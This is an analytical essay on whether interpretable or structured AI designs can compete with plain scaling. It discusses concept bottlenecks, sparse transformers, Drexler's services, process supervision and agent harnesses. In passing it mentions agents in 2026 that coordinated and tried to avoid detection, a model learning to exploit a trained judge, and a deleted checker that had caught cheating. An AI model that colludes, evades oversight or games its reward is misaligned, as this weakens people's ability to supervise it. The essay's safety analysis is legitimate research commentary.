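A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes each prediction in two stages. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present in the input. Another part, usually a weighted sum, calculates the answer from those estimates alone. A model that grades knee X-rays might score "bone spurs" at 0.9 and "narrowed joint" at 0.2, then add the scores using fixed weights to get the grade. A doctor who sees no bone spurs can set that score to zero and get a corrected grade.

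A model that predicts only from a list of named concepts loses any information the list leaves out. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), this often reduces accuracy. The usual remedy is to add a channel where the network learns its own concepts and is penalized for repeating what the named ones already express. This recovers some of the accuracy, but part of every prediction then depends on concepts that nobody has labelled.

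Bottlenecks work best when the task is narrow. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues report that their models matched and sometimes beat ordinary ones at classifying texts, but they describe generating text as harder. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reports that models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters and more than 700 named concepts predicted protein sequences about as well as conventional models. Biologists already catalogue named protein properties, so protein design is closer to Rudin's tables than to ordinary conversation.

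No such catalogue existed for general text, so Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, built one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The company's software collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens (fragments of text) with them. Guide Labs then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The results are the company's own claims about its model.

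Steerling's concept layer comes just before its output. For every token the model might write, it calculates a score:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Because the sum is exact, a user can see how much each concept contributed and increase or decrease that contribution. The model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time to keep the explanation short.

Guide Labs reports that about 89% of the score in the finished model comes from the concept layer. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from named concepts alone. The team kept the remaining, unexplained part because a smaller test model lost too much capability when they forced everything through the concepts.

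The layers that calculate the concepts also remain opaque. They form a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A user might see that the concept "financial advice" contributed to a word, but not how the network came to activate it. If a model were planning to deceive someone, much of the planning would happen in those layers.

Guide Labs says Steerling performs within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, beating Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both from 2023, but losing to four other models that scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. The gap was larger among models trained further to follow instructions. In that group, Steerling scored 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of its five competitors, and beat only one of them.

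None of these comparisons isolates the cost of interpretability, because the models also differ in their data and architecture. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words and writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Its developers also made mistakes unrelated to the concepts, such as hiding too much of the text late in training, and had to repair the damage. But the company had better training data than anyone had in 2023, which probably explains some of its efficiency.

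### Networks with most of their connections removed

A single neuron in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tried to discourage this with a small change called SoLU, the softmax linear unit. It is an activation function, the formula that sets how strongly a neuron responds to its input x:

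SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The softmax gives the neurons in a layer shares that add up to one, and the neurons with the largest inputs get most of the total. A few active neurons therefore suppress the others, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

In blind tests, people quickly found a plausible explanation for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) summarises SoLU as improving interpretability without sacrificing performance. But Anthropic's researchers found signs that other concepts were hidden in weak signals that a later step amplified, and the improvement in interpretability was smaller in their largest models.

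Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a much more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This left each neuron with so few connections that a person could trace a path from input to output.

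The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed parts of the network, replacing each part's activity with its average, until they were left with the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well overall.

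The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, then carries the type of mark to the place where the model must close the quotation. Removing only the parts in these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, which confirms that the models relied on them.

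In another case, the team used its understanding of a circuit to predict a failure. The model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. That average gets weaker as other text accumulates, so the team expected a very long list to fool the model. It did, and long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. Safety researchers would like to find dangerous flaws this way, before anyone encounters them by accident. However, the team needed about a day for each of the three circuits it studied by hand, and the tasks those circuits perform would be trivial for a programmer.

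Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested how much of such a network people could explain without choosing a task first. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, and the rule had to hold on ten new samples of text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the surviving weights they sampled passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on different data. When they compared a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparse training helps, but most of the surviving weights still lack a simple explanation.

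Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They think better engineering could reduce this, since many neurons currently become inactive during training. But part of the penalty comes from hardware, because AI chips are fastest when multiplying solid blocks of numbers. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the circuits built for this and about 60 trillion on its other circuits. A sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so it can't use the fast circuits efficiently. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring that sends each weight to the right place. The researchers conclude that these models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best systems.

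### From a compute penalty to a delay

A hundredfold penalty sounds fatal, but the delay it causes depends on how fast the field is moving. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold penalty means a delay of about 17 months. But developers also find methods that achieve the same result with less computation, which shortens the delay. As an illustration, suppose better methods make computation three times as productive each year, so that effective computation, which combines the two, grows 15-fold. For a penalty of m and g-fold annual growth, the delay is

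ln(m) / ln(g) years.

The table gives the delay for three penalties, along with what it would cost today to match a training run that costs $500 million.

| Compute penalty (m) | Delay if g = 15 | Delay if g = 5 | Cost of matching a $500 million run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | $5 billion |
| 100 | 1.7 years | 2.9 years | $50 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | $500 billion |

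If g is 15, the OpenAI team's estimate corresponds to a delay of 1.7 to 2.6 years. Fast progress keeps the delay short but also makes each year of it more damaging. By the time the sparse model reached today's level, its rivals would have advanced by the same factor of 100 to 1,000.

The formula assumes that the interpretable design gets the same budget as its rivals and benefits equally from better methods, but neither is likely. To match budgets, a company would have to spend as much on a product two years behind as on its best one. Most researchers work on dense networks, and if their improvements helped only those networks, the penalty in this example would triple every year.

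Sparse models would also cost more to run. If an ordinary model answers a question for one cent, a sparse model of the same ability would cost $1 to $10. Cheaper computation lowers both prices but doesn't change the ratio between them. Few customers would pay that much more for an agent that takes thousands of routine steps a day.

The penalty may also grow with scale. Suppose a design starts with a penalty of 10, which doubles with every tenfold increase in the effective computation ordinary systems use. With g at 15, its delay starts at 0.9 years and grows by about 0.3 years each year. After three years, the design is further behind than one with a constant penalty of 100.

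### Whether the penalty grows

Guide Labs has published the most direct evidence on how the penalty for an interpretable design changes with scale. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, using two architectures and varying training compute by a factor of about 1,000. They describe the layer's effect as "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty".

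The concept models were also catching up as they grew, because their prediction error fell faster with added computation. In the standard architecture, which predicts one token after another, error was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. In the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072.

The paper attributes much of this to every model having the same list of concepts, whatever its size. The concept layer made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, and it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model. The layer therefore put the smallest concept models at a greater disadvantage than larger ones. Its shrinking share is an advantage of this design, because the layer adds little to the computation needed to run a large model. However, it also makes it hard to tell whether forcing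 predictions through concepts reduces performance more or less at larger scale.

Steerling's prediction error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 expected from the small models. The mistakes in its training might explain the difference. Its training used about 7.6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth as many as the largest training runs, so the claim of a fixed penalty is untested at the scale where it matters most.

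The company also reports that larger models recognised concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder. But training Steerling to follow instructions nearly doubled a measure of the overlap between named and unnamed concepts. If they overlap, a user can't be sure that turning down a named concept has removed it from the model's computation.

Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their range of 100 to 1,000 is also a single estimate, so it doesn't show whether the penalty rises or falls with scale.

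Other designs are still small. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) tests networks with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters that build each prediction from a sparse mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to similar passages in the training data. Parity bottleneck layers are meant to reduce the inefficiency of inserting very wide interpretable layers into an otherwise narrow network.

So far, the overhead seems to depend on how much of the network a design makes readable. Steerling's concept layer adds little, partly because an opaque transformer does most of the processing before it. Weight sparsity makes every layer readable but requires at least a hundred times as much computation. Neither result shows that people could read every layer of a language model with an overhead a developer would accept.

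### Interpreting ordinary models afterwards

Developers can avoid the penalty by training a model in the usual way and analysing it later. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers found the millions of features in Claude with this kind of analysis. The model stays as capable and fast as before, and developers can start with the best models available.

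The explanations are still incomplete. Gao and colleagues point out that one method needs circuits with thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to account for a model's behaviour. Another, which researchers have used on commercial models, doesn't fully explain what determines where attention heads attend. Barez and colleagues list further problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain from a different random start.

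Madsen and colleagues add that finding information inside a network doesn't prove the network uses it. They also cite work showing that models with almost the same accuracy can produce contradictory explanations. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these criticisms, but the OpenAI team and the academic survey report similar difficulties. The chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons, is easier to read but may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

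As a compromise, the OpenAI team also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one to the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Customers would still use the dense model, so the sparse network's inefficiency would be a research expense. Interpreting a whole frontier model this way would still be prohibitively expensive, but the researchers suggest concentrating on a narrow set of behaviours, such as deception.

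Analysis after training can therefore replace some of what interpretable designs offer, especially when people know which behaviour they are looking for. It can't yet show that a model contains nothing else dangerous. An interpretable design that could show this would have a clear advantage, but Steerling sends part of its output through unnamed concepts, and 85% of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse model failed the test for a simple explanation. Until a design offers a much more complete account, a developer has little reason to accept even a one-year delay for it.

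## Systems assembled from limited, supervised parts

Networks whose inner workings people can read are still expensive, so other researchers would build a capable system from many opaque networks, each with a narrow job, and let people inspect what passes between them. Someone who hires an architect, a surveyor and a builder can't read their minds either, but she knows what she asked each of them to do and can check what they deliver.

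### Drexler's AI services

The fullest statement of this view is Drexler's book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence typically imagined a single mind pursuing its goals. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is a growing collection of services that each perform a task. One of the tasks is developing new services, so the collection can eventually cover everything a general agent could do.

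Suppose a town wants a bridge. It could give one very capable agent a budget and tell it to get the bridge built. Or it could use separate AI services to draft several designs, calculate the loads, estimate the costs and look for faults, and the council would then choose a design. Each service would finish when it delivered its result, and none would need a long-term plan.

Four years later, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* revisited the argument in light of language models. Drexler expects services to compete mainly because he thinks general agents offer "no compelling value" over them. Any technology that could power such an agent could also power a set of services, and a system adapted to one task tends to be cheaper and more reliable at it. Even very fast progress in AI wouldn't need an agent that rewrites itself, because AI research is a collection of tasks. To stop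 the services from conspiring, he would have some compete to propose solutions and others compete to find flaws, and give the critics no memory of earlier rounds.

One reader objected that an owner would pay a lot for an agent that could earn money in any way it found, with almost no supervision. This objection is similar to Gwern's argument that customers want results, not advice. Even if a set of services were able to do all the productive work, it could still lose those customers.

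Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model can translate, summarise and write code. He took this as support for his view, since a general model can fill a narrow role, but conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought and that companies would probably build them. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of 27 articles, proposes steering very capable AI through structured workflows instead of autonomous agents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells AI services, credits Drexler in *Import AI 441* (2026) with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of improving services.

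That credit is fair as a description of the market, but the safety argument is somewhat weaker now. A program that can only calculate loads can't plot against the council, whereas a general model instructed to calculate loads might be able to. The model is limited by the instructions and permissions around it, rather than by its abilities. The incidents of 2026, in which agents coordinated and tried to avoid detection, also make it harder to believe that designers can easily prevent collusion.

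### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the machine-learning lab Ought, were more concerned with how people train the parts. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes two ways to supervise a system. Supervising outcomes means adjusting the system based on how good its results are. Supervising the process means checking that each step is the right thing to do, as programmers do when they reason about what each line of a program contributes.

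Ought gives the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. A process-based system first clarifies the question and searches for studies. For each study, it checks whether the participants resembled her, whether researchers assigned the treatment at random, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. People can demonstrate and correct each step separately. An outcome-based system would learn to go straight from questions to answers that earned high ratings.

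Labelled components aren't enough to make a system process-based. MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi at expert level, has three networks, one of which looks like a world model. But training adjusts all three together to win more games, so the "world model" doesn't have to represent the game in a way anyone could read. The same can happen to a question-answering system after a small change, if its designers stop teaching it to search as people do and let it learn whichever searches lead to highly rated answers. Its searches then no longer have to make sense apart from the answers they lead to.

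Ought expected process-based systems to compete on tasks for which nobody has outcome data. A company can quickly measure whether a video keeps people watching, but would have to wait decades to score a 30-year forecast or a policy on AI. If people could break such tasks into short steps that they know how to judge, a process-based system could do them even though an outcome-based system would have no data to learn from. Judging the steps instead of the outcome would also remove the incentive to game the final measure.

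Ought conceded that the bitter lesson held for tasks that do have outcome data, and said that nobody knew how to make structured systems competitive again in vision and language. It also expected constant pressure to tune good components for overall results, since end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure. It hoped that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, provided that someone had already learned to build them. When trouble came in 2026, the leading companies responded mainly with pauses and monitoring.

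Ought put its ideas into Elicit, a research assistant that reviews scientific literature in steps and became a separate company in 2023. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that since January 2025 people have also called the training idea MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The AI learns from one step at a time, while a supervisor who thinks further ahead decides which steps to approve.

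### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

The London company Conjecture wanted to restrict the reasoning itself. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would reproduce the steps of human thought rather than the brain's neurons, using ordinary code or small networks as convenient, and keep a record of every part they didn't understand. Conjecture compared this record to Rust's requirement that programmers mark any code that might access memory unsafely.

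A system built this way was supposed to stay within roughly human abilities and fail in roughly human ways. Conjecture's test was whether such systems could replace the people in an organisation without drastically changing how the organisation behaved. Existing laws and management practices would then still work, because they are designed for workers with human limits.

Conjecture admitted that this was a slower path to AGI. In a footnote, it compared its position to Deep Blue's, which needed a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess. Sutton had used Deep Blue as an example of the general method winning, so a system that counts as brute force in one decade can look hand-crafted by the next. Conjecture expected to sell its systems anyway. Its *Our Story* argues that businesses want models that behave predictably, and says that the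 Wright brothers beat their rivals by solving control before power.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because an aeroplane that its pilot can't control crashes, so the Wrights' customers could not have bought power without control. People do buy AI agents that behave well in only 99 tasks out of 100. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* raised a different worry, that other developers would copy the new architecture's results without its safety properties if it worked.

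In December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out Conjecture's plans for the approach it was by then calling "cognitive software". In March 2026 Connor Leahy, the company's co-founder and chief executive, announced that the project was ending, and he joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. MIRI had made a similar move from research to advocacy. The closure is weak evidence about the design, because start-ups fail for many reasons and Conjecture had chosen not to share most technical details. But in four years of work, Conjecture did not publicly demonstrate that a system emulating human reasoning could keep up with a large language model.

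### The record of step rewards

Process supervision has a better experimental record, mostly in mathematics, where a grader can judge both the steps and the answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Rewarding correct answers reinforces this trick, while process supervision discourages it by rewarding correct steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions that a language model had written. They trained one reward model to predict these judgments and another to predict only whether the final answer was right. The first model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct. If it gives three steps 0.99 each and a fourth step 0.6, the solution scores about 0.58.

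The team then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest. The step model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the answer model for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer worked for 69.6%. OpenAI suggested in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that process supervision might be "both more performant and more aligned than outcome supervision", but said it didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. If it had held generally, this would have been a clear case of a negative alignment tax.

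The experiment tested whether step judgments help choose among finished solutions, not whether step rewards are the best way to train the model that writes them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried training with step rewards while developing its reasoning model R1, and its 2025 paper listed this among its failed attempts. Individual steps were hard to define outside well-structured mathematics. Automatic judgments of steps were unreliable, and human judgments couldn't be collected at scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit a judge that was itself a trained model. DeepSeek agreed with OpenAI's finding that such a judge helps pick the best of several answers, but concluded that in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

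DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers, which a simple program can check. During this training, R1's first version improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a demanding high-school mathematics competition. Other developers also began training on outcomes, which became the usual way to build reasoning models.

The cost of human labour alone doesn't explain this, since 800,000 judgments at ten seconds each take about 2,200 hours, which any large AI company can afford. But a model in training keeps finding new kinds of solution that human judges must learn to assess, while a program that checks answers can stay the same. This is a small example of the bitter lesson in a setting where a program can check the answer, so Ought's argument about 30-year forecasts is still untested. Rewarding steps inside one large network is also a much weaker safety measure than building a system from separate parts,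 each trained for its own job.

### Why agent workflows disappear

Nearly every AI agent is already an assembled system, because a model needs software around it, called a harness, to act. The harness provides tools and memory and sets the order of steps. Designers usually build it to make the agent more capable, but they could also build supervision into it.

Hand-written workflows tend not to last long. Suppose a model loses track of its goal during long research tasks, so its developer writes a fixed sequence in which it plans, searches, summarises and checks the summary. The next model can keep track of the goal without help. If it finds a gap while summarising, it would do better to search again, but the fixed sequence doesn't let it go back. The workflow now limits the new model, so the developer deletes it.

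ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports a small example from a contest on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, in which one prize entry had its best run with "all of the extra machinery" its author had added turned off. The author warned that scores on the public games were a poor guide to the final ranking, so luck may have played a part.

Strong models can also write the missing structure themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which OpenAI's model could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote four programs that a human designer might once have supplied. The first found routes, and the later ones handled combat, predicted the guards' patrols, and compared Astra's predictions with what happened.

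### Two scores for the same model

The rest of the harness still matters after the workflow is removed. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at them. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a feature called compaction, which summarizes older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

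OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found a large effect when it tested Astra in September. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the model's own notes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by the model's developer. The table shows some results on games that aren't public, with the cost of each run.

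| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as wide when both runs use maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the better harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. TNW also corrected its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the Standard harness.

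Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for a different company's model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reportedly completed every level using Strands Agents' open-source harness, compared with a published score of 30.16%. Strands Agents is advertising its own product, so its claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results.

These harnesses differ from the workflow that the developer deleted because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about mazes or guards and helps on any long task. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something Astra has learned to rely on. Because this kind of software contains so little human knowledge of the task, it can stay useful as models improve, but it also gives people few intermediate steps to supervise.

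### Whether the same software adds safety

A harness can limit an agent as well as help it. It determines which files the agent can open, which commands need a person's approval and what goes into the log. When Astra wrote its own programs for the maze game, it ran them in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and ARC Prize saw no evidence that the model tried to break out.

The Provider Adapter's memory is a less encouraging example. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read the notes that Astra carried from one move to the next, which recorded rules, positions and unfinished plans in algebraic shorthand. The adapter also preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize can't see, so the change that raised the score gave an outside inspector a less complete view of what the model was working from.

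Drexler's proposal for preventing collusion has the same difficulty, because it depends on critics that don't retain memories of earlier work. At maximum effort, the Standard harness's poorer memory lowered Astra's score by 36 points. Poorer memory might harm a critic much less if it judges one proposal at a time, since it doesn't have to learn a game over hundreds of moves. But it would greatly harm a component that works on a long project, and users would want that component to remember.

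ARC Prize and OpenAI measured scores, costs and speed. Neither tested whether a harness changes how often a model does something harmful, so their results can't show that a more capable assembly is safer. They do suggest how a developer could remove a safeguard without noticing. A developer may have added a second model to check each step because the first one made mistakes, and the checker may also have caught attempts to cheat. Once mistakes become rare, deleting the checker makes the agent faster and cheaper, and a benchmark that counts completed tasks won't detect the lost protection against cheating. Ought imagined that a process-based system would contain an evaluator that rejected such changes, but a developer losing customers to a faster agent can delete the evaluator too.

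## Which kinds of structure survive more computation

Developers delete hand-written agent workflows when a better model arrives, but they keep the software that preserves a model's memory. People designed both, so the bitter lesson may threaten some safety structures much more than others. Anyone who wants to build a safe system that lasts has to know which ones.

One way to predict whether a structure will survive more computation is to look at what it contains. Some structures encode what people believe about a subject, such as a chess program's rule that a castled king is safer. Others contain little about any subject and mainly help a system use computation. Examples are search, proof checkers and attention, which lets a transformer combine information from anywhere in its input. Sutton was objecting to the first kind when he warned against building in "how we think we think". On this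 reading, a safety structure will survive if it resembles a proof checker but not if it resembles the castling rule.

But people tend to sort structures this way only after the structures have succeeded or failed. Convolution builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image, yet Sutton counted it among the few ideas that modern vision networks need. If it had failed, he could just as easily have listed it with the discarded edge detectors.

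### Brooks and Nielsen on Sutton's history

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His first example was convolution. He thought that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in an image would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks also argued that Sutton overlooked human work that learning methods shift elsewhere rather than remove. He described a vision network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error, because they know stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour in any light. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn the correction. Brooks argued that the second option relies on just as much human knowledge. He said the same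 about designing architectures and special chips, and wanted researchers to compare the total cost of each approach, including electricity.

Brooks was right that the work moves, but it matters where. A network usually improves when trained on ten times as many labelled pictures, whereas Lenat's team found that each new hand-written fact needed its own list of exceptions and assumptions. Brooks also called the cost of large training runs unsustainable, and companies have since increased their spending enormously.

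The physicist Michael Nielsen classed Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second, as Sutton's account would suggest, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. For example, it gave a rook credit for standing on an open file, a column with no pawns in the way, and about half that credit if a pawn blocked the file but could capture an enemy pawn. The half credit was critical in one of the 1997 games against Kasparov.

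Nielsen agreed that AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, later supported Sutton's view. But he objected that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and guessed that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. He also thought Sutton had chosen his examples selectively. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator, and better algorithms have done more than faster chips to speed up the factoring of large numbers. AI models now write a lot of software, but that software is still ordinary code.

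Nielsen quotes an amendment to the bitter lesson from Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thought the lesson applies more where knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically". This is a useful guide for safety because engineers can specify a battery's minimum charge exactly, but nobody can define harmful advice that precisely.

### Measuring the benefit at several scales

A fairer test ignores what a structure contains and asks whether its benefit grows, holds or shrinks as computation rises. Researchers build a system with and without the structure, train both versions at several budgets and compare them. In many fields, a model's error falls with training compute C according to a power law:

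error = F × C^(−γ).

F sets the overall level of error, and γ sets how quickly more computation reduces it. If the structured design has a larger γ, its advantage grows. If the two designs have the same γ but the structured one has a smaller F, its advantage holds. If the structured design has a smaller γ, any advantage shrinks and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

A safety structure can pass this test without improving performance. The rule about castling exists to win games, so it is useless once its benefit reaches zero, but a part that prevents accidents is still worth having then because it does not reduce performance. Such a part seriously struggles to compete only if it makes the system worse by an amount that keeps growing, as the argument against engineered structure assumes. The test also answers the charge of hindsight if researchers run it on small systems and publish a forecast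 before they know which design wins, though such forecasts can be wrong.

### Convolution against attention

The main evidence on convolution dates from 2020 to 2023. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and combines them using attention. It matched the performance of a standard convolutional network with a quarter to half of the computation, which is strong evidence against Brooks's prediction. Hybrids of the two did slightly better than pure transformers when computation was limited, but the difference vanished for larger models. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have expected convolution to die out.

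Convolution did much better in later studies. The network in *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and matched a vision transformer trained on 23 times as much data. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), modernised convolutional networks performed at least as well as Swin transformers, a popular type of vision transformer, of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained a purely convolutional network, NFNet, on about four billion labelled images. The table compares it with vision transformers on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Training compute is in hours on one core of a Google AI chip, and the hours for the transformers are the team's estimates.

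| Network | Design | Training cost (core hours) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Attention | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Attention | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Attention | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because the amount of computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. They also noted that their network was tuned for one chip and does less well on others.

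Convolution's benefit therefore shrank to roughly zero and stayed there at these budgets. A safety structure with the same record would be a success. The 2020 forecast went wrong partly because researchers had compared new transformers with outdated convolutional networks. Interpretable designs have also had far less engineering effort than ordinary transformers, which may explain part of the penalty measured today.

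### Built-in symmetry

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. A network is called equivariant if its outputs are guaranteed to follow its inputs in this way. Researchers can build this property into the architecture, or they can use data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on many rotated copies of each example so that it can learn the pattern.

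*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one on simulations of solid objects falling and colliding. Each network took two moments of a simulation as input and predicted the next. The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. At the rate its error fell with added computation, the ordinary network would have needed about 13 times as much to catch up.

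By the test above, this advantage held or shrank slightly. The fitted value of γ was 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the ordinary one. Taken literally, those values imply that the ordinary network would match the equivariant one at around 10^27 operations, somewhat more than today's largest training runs use. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and 10^27 is 100 million times the largest budget the team tried. Brehmer and colleagues also counted idealised operations. Two runs with the same count could differ tenfold in duration, and the equivariant network used the chips less efficiently, so much of its advantage might disappear in practice.

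In a later experiment, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with computation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces in molecules. γ was 0.142 for the network with no built-in symmetry and rose with the amount of symmetry, reaching 0.403 for the most elaborate design. To halve its error, the unconstrained network would need about 130 times as much computation, and the most elaborate one less than six times as much. The pattern was similar when they measured training time instead of operations. Penalising the unconstrained network during training whenever it broke the symmetry left γ unchanged, so in this case training a network to follow a rule didn't reproduce the effect of building the rule into its architecture.

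Ngo and Ravanbakhsh didn't use a transformer as their unconstrained network because they had found transformers unstable to train at larger sizes on this task. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained a billion-parameter transformer on data from the same collection of molecules. Its only inputs were the atoms' types and coordinates, plus overall facts such as electric charge. With the same training compute, its predictions of energies and forces were competitive with those of the type of network that had scaled best for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. It also learned to pay less attention to distant atoms, with the attention falling off at about the distance where physicists set the cutoff by hand.

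The large advantage in the first molecular experiment may therefore reflect a weak baseline. But Kreiman and colleagues claim parity only on certain measures. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the two designs directly at many different amounts of compute, using well-tuned transformers.

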